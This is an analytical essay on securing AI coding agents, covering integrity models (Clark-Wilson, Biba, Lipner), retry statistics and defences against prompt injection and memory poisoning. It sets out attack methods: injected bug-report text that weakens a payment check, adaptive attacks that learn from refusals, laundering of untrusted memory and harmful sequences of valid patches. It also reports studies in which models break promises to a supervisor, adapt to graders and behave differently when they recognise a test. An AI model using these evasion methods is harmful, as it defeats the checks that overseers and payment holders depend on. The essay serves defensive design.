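If a check misses a bad change with probability q, it stops n independent attempts with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. At least one attempt therefore succeeds with probability

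1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

At q = 5.5%, three attempts succeed about 16% of the time and twenty about 68%.

Real attempts are rarely independent. A deterministic check that rejects a patch will reject it every time, so n counts only attempts that differ in some way the check can detect. A reviewing model may give a different verdict on the same patch, so resubmitting it unchanged can work.

Prompt injection tests show how inaccurate the formula can be. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks on that older model.

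| Attempts | Success if attempts were independent | Measured success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The measured figures rise more slowly, probably because q varies from case to case. If half the cases were immune and the other half had q = 9.4%, the average would also start at 4.7%, but it would level off at 50% however many times the attacker tried. Making some kinds of attack impossible therefore protects better against a persistent adversary than making every attack a little harder. The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, fits this pattern. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that attacks in a constrained coding environment failed in all 200 attempts, even without extra safeguards. When the model controlled a computer's screen, the attackers' success rate without safeguards rose from 17.8% on the first attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards,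 it still reached 57.1%. These figures are for injected instructions, so they don't estimate q for bad patches.

A cap on attempts per run or per agent doesn't limit the total. GitHub's workflows limit how many pull requests an agent may open per run, but someone can start more runs. If each of ten agents may try three times, the company faces 30 attempts, and at q = 5.5% the chance that at least one succeeds is about 82%. The company should instead cap attempts for each person directing agents and for each part of the code. The cap on each part of the code also limits an outsider who uses many accounts.

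Escalation after a refusal can do more than a cap, depending on what the person does. Suppose the first refusal sends the patch to an employee who misses 20% of bad changes. The overall chance of success is then

0.055 + 0.945 × 0.2 ≈ 24%,

which is worse than allowing three automatic attempts. The employee has only given the patch a second chance, with a weaker check. If the employee instead investigates what the agent was doing and suspends it, success stays at 5.5%, and a failed attempt has a cost again.

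Reviewing models also refuse correct patches. At the rates Cuadron and Gupta measured, if an agent submitted 30 correct patches in an afternoon, Claude Opus 5.5 would wrongly refuse about two and GPT-6 Astra 17 or 18, which is more than any employee could investigate. The company should escalate refusals that honest work seldom causes, such as a refused attempt to change a permission list, and leave the agent free to fail ordinary tests on its own machine.

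### Learning from refusals

The retry formula keeps q, the chance that each attempt succeeds, fixed, but an adversary that learns raises it. If q starts at 5.5% and doubles after each refusal, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is about 34% instead of 16%. Even if the adversary sees only a yes or no each time, ten answers can distinguish 2¹⁰ possibilities, enough to locate a hidden size limit anywhere between 1 and 1,024 lines.

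In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) measured how long defences last against an attacker that learns. Their target was a chatbot whose instructions contained three secrets. An attacking model made ten attempts per round, kept the most successful ones and revised them. After 25 rounds, all five defences that relied on a model to resist or spot attacks had begun to leak, but none had fully failed. In longer runs, all five leaked all three secrets, the first in round 39 and the last in round 277.

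Leak scores stayed low for a long time and then jumped within a single round, so a company that waited for its defences to weaken visibly would get little warning. A test of 250 attempts would also have missed the failure of a defence that failed after 2,770. Combining the defences helped. Without an output filter, the combination leaked small fragments in 23 of 5,000 attempts, but no complete secret.

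If the merge pipeline returns only "rejected", an adversary learns more slowly, but so does an honest agent. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, naming the failed tests helped an agent more than a bare rejection did. The company can give detailed errors for the tests that the agent runs while it works, and reveal very little about the hidden tests and reviews that decide the merge. It should also change the hidden tests from time to time, since every verdict reveals something about them.

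### Harmful sequences of valid changes

Suppose an agent submits a patch that lets suppliers update their bank details by attaching a form to an invoice. A maintainer approves it because staff still phone each supplier to confirm new details. A month later, another patch saves staff time by skipping the phone call for suppliers the company has been paying for more than a year. Each patch is reasonable given the code its reviewer had in mind. Together, they let anyone who can imitate an established supplier's invoice redirect payments meant for that supplier.

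The induction argument seems to rule this out, so a harmful sequence has to come from one of two causes.

In one case, whoever certified the second patch made a mistake. They checked it against the repository as it was before the first patch, or tested too few features together. A fuller check of the combined code could have found the problem.

The company may also care about something that can't be determined from the files alone. For example, it may want a person to read any payment code written by an agent that has just read a stranger's web page. Two repositories can have identical files when only one meets this requirement, so V(s) cannot express it if s contains only the files. The solution is to add the relevant history h to the state and certify V(s, h) instead.

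The control records that programs read in Clark and Wilson's day were a version of this, but they left the ordering rules hidden inside the programs. CSUN's lecture slide *Dependencies* calls Clark-Wilson triples "stateless", meaning that the permissions don't record earlier changes. The slide recommends separation of duty, usually through two signatures, but this helps only if at least one signer knows about the earlier changes.

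Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, subtitled "Policies on Paths", propose making the history an explicit part of every rule. A path is the sequence of steps that an agent has taken in a task. Before each new step, a policy engine outside the agent evaluates functions of the form

π(agent, path so far, proposed action, shared record) → a number from 0 to 1,

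where the result is the probability that the action would violate the policy. The shared record holds facts about other agents, so the engine can detect a violation that two agents commit between them. Depending on the result, it lets the action proceed, pauses for a hint or a person's approval, or blocks it and ends the task.

Ordinary access control is the special case that ignores the path. Rule E2 is slightly richer because it names the data as well as the procedure, but it ignores the path too. The payments company could use the path in a policy that returns 1 if an agent proposes to edit payment code after reading an unreviewed web page and no person has approved the change since. The engine can keep a few values, such as whether the agent has read outside text, and update them after every step instead of rereading the whole path.

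The design moves ordering rules from certified programs into enforcement, as Clark and Wilson wanted. It also has considerable costs:

- If the engine stops working, the company has to halt its agents or let them run without the policies. Kaptein and colleagues accept only the first option where regulations require guarantees.
- Agents that act at the same moment may see an outdated shared record. Strict consistency prevents this but slows them down.
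- The engine combines policies with 1 − ∏(1 − πⱼ). Twenty policies that each give an action a score of 0.05 produce a combined score of 64%, so the engine could block work to which no single policy objects.
- Nobody yet has the data to confirm that a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of a violation. In the authors' own product, the scores indicate only severity.
- An agent can write a script that performs many actions, and the engine may see running it as one step. Coding agents do this constantly.

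Somebody also has to think of the harmful sequence beforehand. If a team sorts its changes into 50 kinds, there are 2,450 ordered pairs of different kinds and 117,600 ordered triples. The path covers only a single task, but the patches in the bank-details example came from different tasks a month apart. For a codebase, the engine would have to keep its record for as long as the code remains in use.

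Kaptein and colleagues assume that agents do not model the engine and plan around it. They consider this reasonable for current agents but fragile, since an agent with long-term memory and access to its own scores could learn which paths stay under the limits. The paper describes a useful way to write rules about history, but it contains no experiments and gives no evidence that those rules would stop an adversary that studies them. All three authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, which develops the product.

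### Checks that an adversary can persuade

An adversary who writes a patch can use its text, including the comments, to try to influence the model reviewing it. Most research on this weakness concerns injected instructions in general rather than code review, and it measures how much worse a learned defence performs once the attacker can adapt to it.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares a fixed set of attacks with adaptive attacks, which change in response to results. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, the attackers' highest success rate, averaged over the defences tested, was 21.7% with the fixed set and 41.8% with adaptive attacks. Some defences that looked strongest in the fixed tests let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks. On another small model, the average rose by 11.5 percentage points. Larger models may resist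 better, but the comparison shows how much a fixed test can overstate protection. A fixed test can also rank defences wrongly. In tests for *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), which of two defences was stronger on one model depended on whether the attacks were fixed or adaptive.

Persuasion has no effect on a deterministic check, which applies the same rule to every text. When Deep and colleagues added a filter that blocked any response containing text from the chatbot's instructions, they recorded no leaks in 15,000 attempts. However, their scoring also looked for exact text, so both the filter and the scoring could have missed a secret conveyed in altered form. Some of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tests of such defences.

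Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) ran a better test in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. They evaluated Progent, a program that checks each of an agent's tool calls against a list of permissions.

| Condition | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
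| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The defence withstood the adaptive attack, but the evidence is weak. The agent used a small, weak model, and the adaptive attack may have done worse than the standard one because its milder wording was less likely to influence the agent. Progent also lets a model update the permissions, so it isn't purely deterministic. The defence also led to far fewer completed tasks and about 15 times as many model calls. By contrast, *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues, tested twelve defences that mostly try to recognise or resist malicious text. According to Narisetty and colleagues, adaptive attacks broke most of them more than 90% of the time.

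A proof gives firmer support than any of these trials. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) combines a learned defence with a proved boundary on which actions untrusted text can authorise. The learned defence stopped 94% of attacks in fixed tests and modestly fewer under adaptive attack. None of 12 adaptive attempts crossed the proved boundary. That result alone would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 22%, so confidence in the boundary has to come from the proof.

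If a deterministic check's path list omits a control file, the check will admit every edit to that file until someone corrects the list, and an agent that finds the gap can tell its copies. Once the list is corrected, the gap stays closed, and an ordinary test can confirm that. Nobody can be as sure that retraining has removed a weakness from a reviewing model, which is a further reason to let such a model only add refusals. Narisetty and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could succeed using only authorised actions, which is how the bank-details patches would get through.

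### Checks that become targets

An agent can become good at passing the company's pipeline without studying it. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding outputs that a grader scores highly, and for coding models the grader is often a set of tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this training makes a model follow the grader when users or developers want something else. The study used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run, without safety training.

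In one experiment, two copies of each version were trained further on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both were then given a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, even though using it was the way to finish the task.

| Version of the model | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
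|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. In 14 tests of coding style, the model's average tendency to side with the grader also increased over four stages of training. Its choices in conflicts between users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that later versions had merely become better at absorbing documents. The study covers one training run of an older model and mostly short tasks, and Højmark and colleagues caution that the added training may have had side effects.

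More training against the same grader may not fix the problem. When the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the developers, so both get the same score. When the grader makes mistakes, the model that follows the grader scores higher.

A company that never trains a model can still create this pressure by choosing models, instruction files or agent-written rules according to how often their patches pass. Suppose careful agents pass 90% of the time and agents tuned to the check pass 95%. If each round of selection keeps agents in proportion to their pass rates, the ratio of tuned to careful agents after k rounds has grown by a factor of

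(0.95 / 0.90)ᵏ,

which is about 15 after 50 rounds. The numbers are illustrative, but they show how a small flaw in a check can have a large effect on which agents a company ends up using.

A verification procedure is especially vulnerable to adaptation because it runs repeatedly in the same form. If the nightly tests contain only British dates, selection favours agents that handle British dates. The tests then become a poorer guide to the rest of the code, even if nobody changes them.

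Agents may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Until someone measures the effect, the company should not assume that an agent that behaves well in a staged test will also behave well in ordinary work.

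The best defense is to check real work using measures that aren't used to train or select the agents. An auditor can randomly sample merged patches and compare the resulting payments with invoices. The company can also write new tests every quarter and compare pass rates on the old and new sets. If agents keep improving on the old tests but not on the new ones, they have probably adapted to the old tests specifically.

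### Failures that a perfect implementation would leave

Suppose the company implemented the Clark-Wilson model perfectly, so that nobody could bypass the enforcement rules and every certifier correctly judged whether a procedure preserved validity as the company defined it.

| Failure | What is at fault | Would it remain? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent starts a subagent with checks switched off | Implementation of E1 | No |
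| A path list omits a control file | Certification | No |
| Injected text persuades a reviewing model | Use of a model's judgement in place of enforcement | Only where no program can make the decision |
| Repeated attempts get past a fallible reviewer | The assumption that attempts are rare and costly | Yes |
| A harmful history leaves every state valid | The assumption that validity depends only on the current state | Yes, unless the state includes the history |
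| Agents adapt to the check | The assumption that a check does not shape those it checks | Yes, wherever the check differs from what the company wants |

Repeated attempts would no longer work against properties that a procedure checks completely, because q would be zero. They would still work against decisions that need judgement, such as whether a patch does what suppliers need. E2 permits or forbids an operation but does not limit how often someone may try it. The company could add such a limit and include history in the protected state without abandoning the model.

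Adaptation to the check is harder to fix. It would be harmless only if the definition of "valid" captured everything the company wanted, which no definition is likely to do. Collusion between copies of a model would also remain a problem, since Clark and Wilson explicitly assumed there would be no collusion.

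## Would information-flow models do better?

Under rule E2, an agent has the same permissions whether or not it has just read a stranger's web page. Information-flow models address this gap by labeling data according to how much people trust its source, then restricting where the data may go.

### Biba's integrity levels

Kenneth Biba of the MITRE Corporation published the best-known integrity model of this kind in 1977. It gives an integrity level to every subject, meaning a person or running program, and to every object, such as a file. The payments company might put outside bug reports and web pages at level 1, employees' drafts at level 2 and the default branch at level 3. If i(x) is the level of x, the strict version of the model has two main rules:

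- No reading down: subject s may read object o only if i(o) ≥ i(s).
- No writing up: subject s may write to object o only if i(s) ≥ i(o).

Information-flow integrity models stop untrusted data from flowing up to more trusted levels. This reverses the Orange Book's secrecy rules, which stop secrets from flowing down.

Under the strict rules, an agent working at level 3 could not open an outside bug report at all. Biba also described a low-water-mark version, which lets a subject read anything but lowers its level to match:

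i(s) becomes min(i(s), i(o)) whenever s reads o.

A subject that reads untrusted data can therefore no longer write trusted data. Suppose text from a level 1 web page passes through one agent into a summary, and then through a second agent into a patch. Each agent drops to the level of what it read and can write only at that level or below, so the text cannot reach anything above level 1. This holds however many times the agents reword the text, and even if nobody recognises it as malicious.

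### Lipner's labels for commercial work

In *Non-Discretionary Controls for Commercial Applications*, Lipner (1982) tried to use labels to represent the practices of a well-run company, where programmers work on a separate system, users run only finished programs, and code moves into production through a special, audited process. *Lipner's Model*, a University of Texas lecture by Young, describes the scheme. Each person and file has a secrecy label and an integrity label, and each label combines a level with categories such as "production" and "development". An ordinary user can read production code, and so run it, but cannot change it because the code has a higher integrity level. An application developer can change code in development but has no access to the production category.

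Finished code needs new labels before it can move from development to production, and, as Young points out, neither the secrecy rules nor Biba's offer an obvious way to change them. Lipner therefore gave system controllers a special right, called "downgrade", to move the code. In a repository, this step is the merge. Lipner's labels would keep a coding agent away from the default branch, but the controller could not use them to decide which patches to merge.

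Clark and Wilson first objected that labels, in both schemes, cannot express the three-part permissions of rule E2. If a clerk may run two programs and write to two files, labels alone cannot require the clerk to use a particular program for each file. Clark and Wilson also objected to how Biba's model handles input. Business programs routinely turn what a clerk types into a valid record, but under Biba's rules this raises the data's integrity level, which only a specially trusted subject may do. Rule C5 instead lets people certify the program that does the conversion.

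### The low-water mark at the payments company

Suppose the company lets its agent merge small fixes automatically. A stranger reports that the parser misreads a date, and the report contains an injected instruction to weaken the check on changed bank details. The agent fixes the parser and weakens the check in the same patch. No test covers that check, so the tests pass.

Under the Clark-Wilson model, the patch merges because the user, procedure and data match a permission, and the pipeline checks the patch's contents but not what the agent read before writing it. Under the low-water mark model, the agent drops from level 3 to level 1 when it opens the report, so it can no longer write to the default branch.

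The rule would also block an honest fix. Sending the patch through the merge pipeline would not help, because the pipeline has to read the patch and would fall to level 1 too. A maintainer who read the report would also fall to level 1. Applied consistently, the rule would prevent anyone from fixing a bug reported by an outsider.

Agents would also lose their level quickly. If a job involves reading 20 items, and each has an independent 10% chance of coming from outside, the agent ends up at level 1 in about 88% of jobs (1 − 0.9²⁰). These numbers are illustrative, but coding agents read a lot of documentation, error logs and library code that strangers wrote. A workable system needs a way to raise levels again, and the method chosen largely determines how much protection is left.

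### Filtering what the agent reads

GitHub's agentic workflows include a version of "no reading down". GitHub Next lists four levels, and a team can exclude content below the one it chooses: "merged", "approved" for content from owners, members and collaborators, "unapproved" for other contributors, and "none" for strangers with no history. GitHub's *Automated Repository Maintenance* explains that the system removes items below the chosen level before it assembles the agent's context, so the agent never sees any injection in them. Public repositories require at least "approved" by default.

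This also hides honest bug reports. In one of GitHub's examples, a maintenance workflow lowers the minimum to "unapproved" so that it can read outside contributors' issues. The workflow then relies for protection on the agent's read-only access and the later checks on the agent's requests, which are Clark-Wilson controls.

The level also depends on who posted the text, even if someone else wrote it. Private repositories have no minimum level by default, according to GitHub, and everything in them counts as approved anyway. If an employee at the payments company pastes a customer's email into a private issue, the email gets the same level as the employee's own writing.

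Under GitHub's specification, stored memory has a separate branch for each level, and only runs at that level may write to it. This stops a less trusted run from planting text for a more trusted one to read. The specification calls such planting a violation of Bell-LaPadula, but that model, the secrecy model behind the Orange Book, permits writing to a higher level. The rule against doing so comes from the Biba model.

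### Planning before reading

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, derives the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone. Untrusted data can supply values for those calls but cannot add new ones. CaMeL also tracks where each value came from and uses fixed policies to determine which values may go into which call.

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, assess CaMeL and ten other defences against four properties. An agent has all four, which they call intent-to-execution integrity, if

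- every action traces back to an instruction from an authenticated user (instruction integrity),
- data reaches only the destinations it is allowed to reach (data flow integrity),
- every tool does only what it declares (tool integrity), and
- irrelevant text cannot sway the agent's decisions (judgment integrity).

They rate CaMeL as fully enforcing the first two and not addressing the others. None of the 11 defences fully enforces all four, although three partly cover each of the four. The ratings come from analysing the designs, with no new measurements of attacks or completed tasks.

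For the bank-details attack, a CaMeL-style plan might be to read the report, edit the parser, run the tests and open a pull request. The injected instruction could not add an edit to another file. But programmers rarely know which file to edit until they have seen an error message or followed a call through the code, and an outsider may have written some of what they read. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that planning without untrusted content severely restricts an agent on such tasks, and that relaxing the separation brings the risk back. The model also writes the patch after reading the report, so a harmful change inside the parser could still fit the plan.

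### Labels that survive in memory

An agent's memory can carry untrusted text past the end of a task. Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *ClawMMU*, propose labelling every piece of memory with its owner, the tasks that may use it, its origins and its authority. Web pages and tool results enter at the lowest authority, Evidence, which the model may read but not act on. The owner's messages enter at the highest, Policy. Anything that the agent derives from memory follows a low-water-mark rule:

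authority of a summary = lowest authority among its inputs.

The system gives the model's output the lowest authority, because injected text may have influenced it. Only the owner can raise the authority level, directly or through an approval given in advance. When the agent calls a tool, the system traces each security-relevant value, such as a payee, to its source and refuses the call if the source lacks authority.

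ClawMMU can also withdraw trust. Each source has a counter, and each summary stores the counter values of its sources. If the owner revokes a false bug report, its counter goes up, and ClawMMU stops trusting every summary that stored the old value, including copies in old backups. The Clark-Wilson log would help an investigator find those summaries but would not disable them.

Applied literally, the rule classifies every patch as Evidence because a model wrote it, so the owner would have to approve each one. As an exception, Hu and colleagues let reviewers mark a tool's argument as safe to accept from any source. A company could mark the patch text this way while still checking the target branch. The patch text would then pass unexamined, and the merge pipeline would have to catch any harm in it. Nobody has built ClawMMU yet, so there are no figures for its security or how often it would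 interrupt the owner.

### Agreement between independent sources

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) draws on both families for a way to raise authority. It cites Biba for the rule that untrusted memory may not cause an action, and Clark and Wilson for the exception. If an untrusted memory supplies an important value, such as a bank account number, the action goes ahead only when at least two independent trusted sources confirm the value or the user approves that exact action.

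Louck's main concern is laundering, in which untrusted text loses its label. An agent may rewrite a web page as its own note, a trusted tool may repeat an attacker's text, or several planted items may seem to confirm one another. Louck tested defences against all three, as well as against direct attacks, on eight models.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Confirmed legitimate actions allowed |
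|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Scoring how trustworthy the content looks | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Tracing how the memory was derived | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| Louck's design | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Louck also tested a stand-in for designs like CaMeL. The stand-in did no better than no defence, but it treated all stored memory as clean, so the result does not measure CaMeL itself.

The zeros in the last row follow mostly from the rule, which ordinary code enforces outside the model. A model checker confirmed the rule in all 3,270 states of a small version of the system. These results assume that the system correctly labels each item's origin when the item arrives.

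In a related experiment, the full design completed 96% of legitimate tasks, the same as an undefended agent. Without the upgrade, attacks still failed, but completed tasks fell to 77%. The size of that drop depends on how many test tasks needed outside information, so a coding agent that works mainly from bug reports would probably lose much more.

Independence matters as much between sources as it does between code reviewers. When attackers controlled two sources that shared an upstream provider, a simple count of confirmations let 67% of attacks through. Counting the pair as one source reduced this to zero. When the two compromised sources were independent, 67% of attacks got through with both counting methods, and requiring a third source stopped them.

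The payments company could use corroboration to check its table of date formats. It could confirm that a supplier writes the day first by reading the supplier's contract and separately asking an employee in accounts. Corroboration would not work for a 200-line patch, because no contract or registry contains the correct code to compare the patch with.

### Narrow upgrades for code

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tests a method designed partly for repositories. Trusted code extracts a specific value from untrusted text, checks it and approves it for one purpose. For example, the path of the file to edit may come from an error log, but the same log cannot be used to choose the tool or mark the change as approved. For a patch, a validator approves the exact change to the repository, and the system refuses to apply the patch if anything differs from what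 was approved, including the starting commit.

In 400 live repository tasks, Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised changes. The agents completed 231 tasks safely (58%). Of the rest, 73 failed because the system could not parse the agent's output, 61 because the change received no authorisation, and 35 because an authorised change did not do the job. The method is therefore usable for some coding work, but for now it would leave the company with many unfinished fixes.

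### Three questions for each family

Any mechanism that raises an integrity level does the job that C5 gives to a transformation procedure, so someone still has to certify it. The newer designs differ mainly in what people have to certify, which may be a policy, a list of safe arguments, a set of independent sources or a validator.

| Model or system | Does it track where a change came from? | Does it limit how data may change? | Does it divide authority? |
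|---|---|---|---|
| Biba | Yes, by level | No, a subject with write access may write anything | No |
| Lipner | Yes, by level and category | Partly, since users run only production programs | Partly, between developers, users and controllers |
| Clark-Wilson | Only whether input is constrained | Yes, through certified procedures | Yes |
| CaMeL | Yes, for each value | Partly, through policies on tool calls | No |
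| ClawMMU | Yes, including through memory | Partly, through checks on tool arguments | Partly, since only the owner can raise authority |
| Louck's design | Yes, including through memory | Partly, through checks on important values | Yes, when it relies on two sources |
| Santos-Grueiro's design | Yes, for each field | Yes, by approving the exact effect | Only if the company's policy requires separate approval |

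### The case for combining them

Wei and Xiong argue that agents need both families in one test. In their model, a user grants an agent a set of permitted effects, C, before the task starts. Each tool call c has a certified list of everything it might do, κ(c). The call goes ahead only if

κ(c) ⊆ C,

the labels on the data permit the flow, any required approvals are in place, and the task has enough of its budget left. Untrusted text may influence which permitted action the agent chooses, but it cannot add to C. Actions that nobody can undo, such as payments, also need fresh human approval and separation of duty.

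All agents working on a task share one budget, and the system reserves part of that budget before each action. Another budget can cover all of one user's tasks. If the payments company counted merge attempts against such a budget, it would limit retries, which E2 does not do.

Wei and Xiong mapped 55 recent systems onto the five parts of their model, which cover grants, plans, delegation, data flow and changing state. No system covered all five, so the combination is unusual, but the paper does not test whether the model works better in use.

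The weakest part for coding agents is κ(c), the list of effects a call could have. The guarantee requires the list to be complete, and Wei and Xiong acknowledge that a wrong list breaks the guarantee without warning. For a merge, a complete list would include everything the new code might do once it runs, and no program can work that out for every patch. The company could certify a shorter list, such as "changes the parser file", but that would cover the effect on the repository and omit the effect on payments.

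Even so, the company could benefit from labels without adopting the whole model. A policy on an agent's path, like those Kaptein and colleagues propose, could already require a person's approval after the agent reads outside text. If the software that runs the agent also labeled the pull request with the lowest level of anything the agent read, that information would remain available after the task. In the bank-details example, the patch would then go to a person even though every test passed. The reviewer might still miss the weakened check, but the company would be using its limited reviewing time on changes where an outsider had a chance to interfere.

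### Trusted sources can be wrong

Neither family of models checks whether code is correct. Suppose a trusted developer, rather than a stranger, tells the agent that every supplier writes the day first. The agent reads only approved files, its patch keeps the highest integrity level throughout, and two colleagues approve it. The agent has produced the same faulty day-first fix, but the change satisfies both Biba and Clark-Wilson. In Santos-Grueiro's trial, 35 of the 266 authorised changes (13%) failed to do what the task required.

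Judgment integrity would not close this gap either. Qu and colleagues define it as

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d),

where J is the agent's decision, q is the user's request, d is the material the agent reads, and δ is added text that should not affect the right answer. A false statement about a supplier's date format does affect the answer, so an agent could satisfy this definition and still believe it.

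Following the labels can even lead the company away from the best evidence. The American supplier knows how it writes dates, but its email gets the lowest integrity level because it comes from outside, while the developer's guess gets the highest. The company should let the agent read the email as evidence and have someone in accounts confirm it with the supplier before anyone changes the date format.
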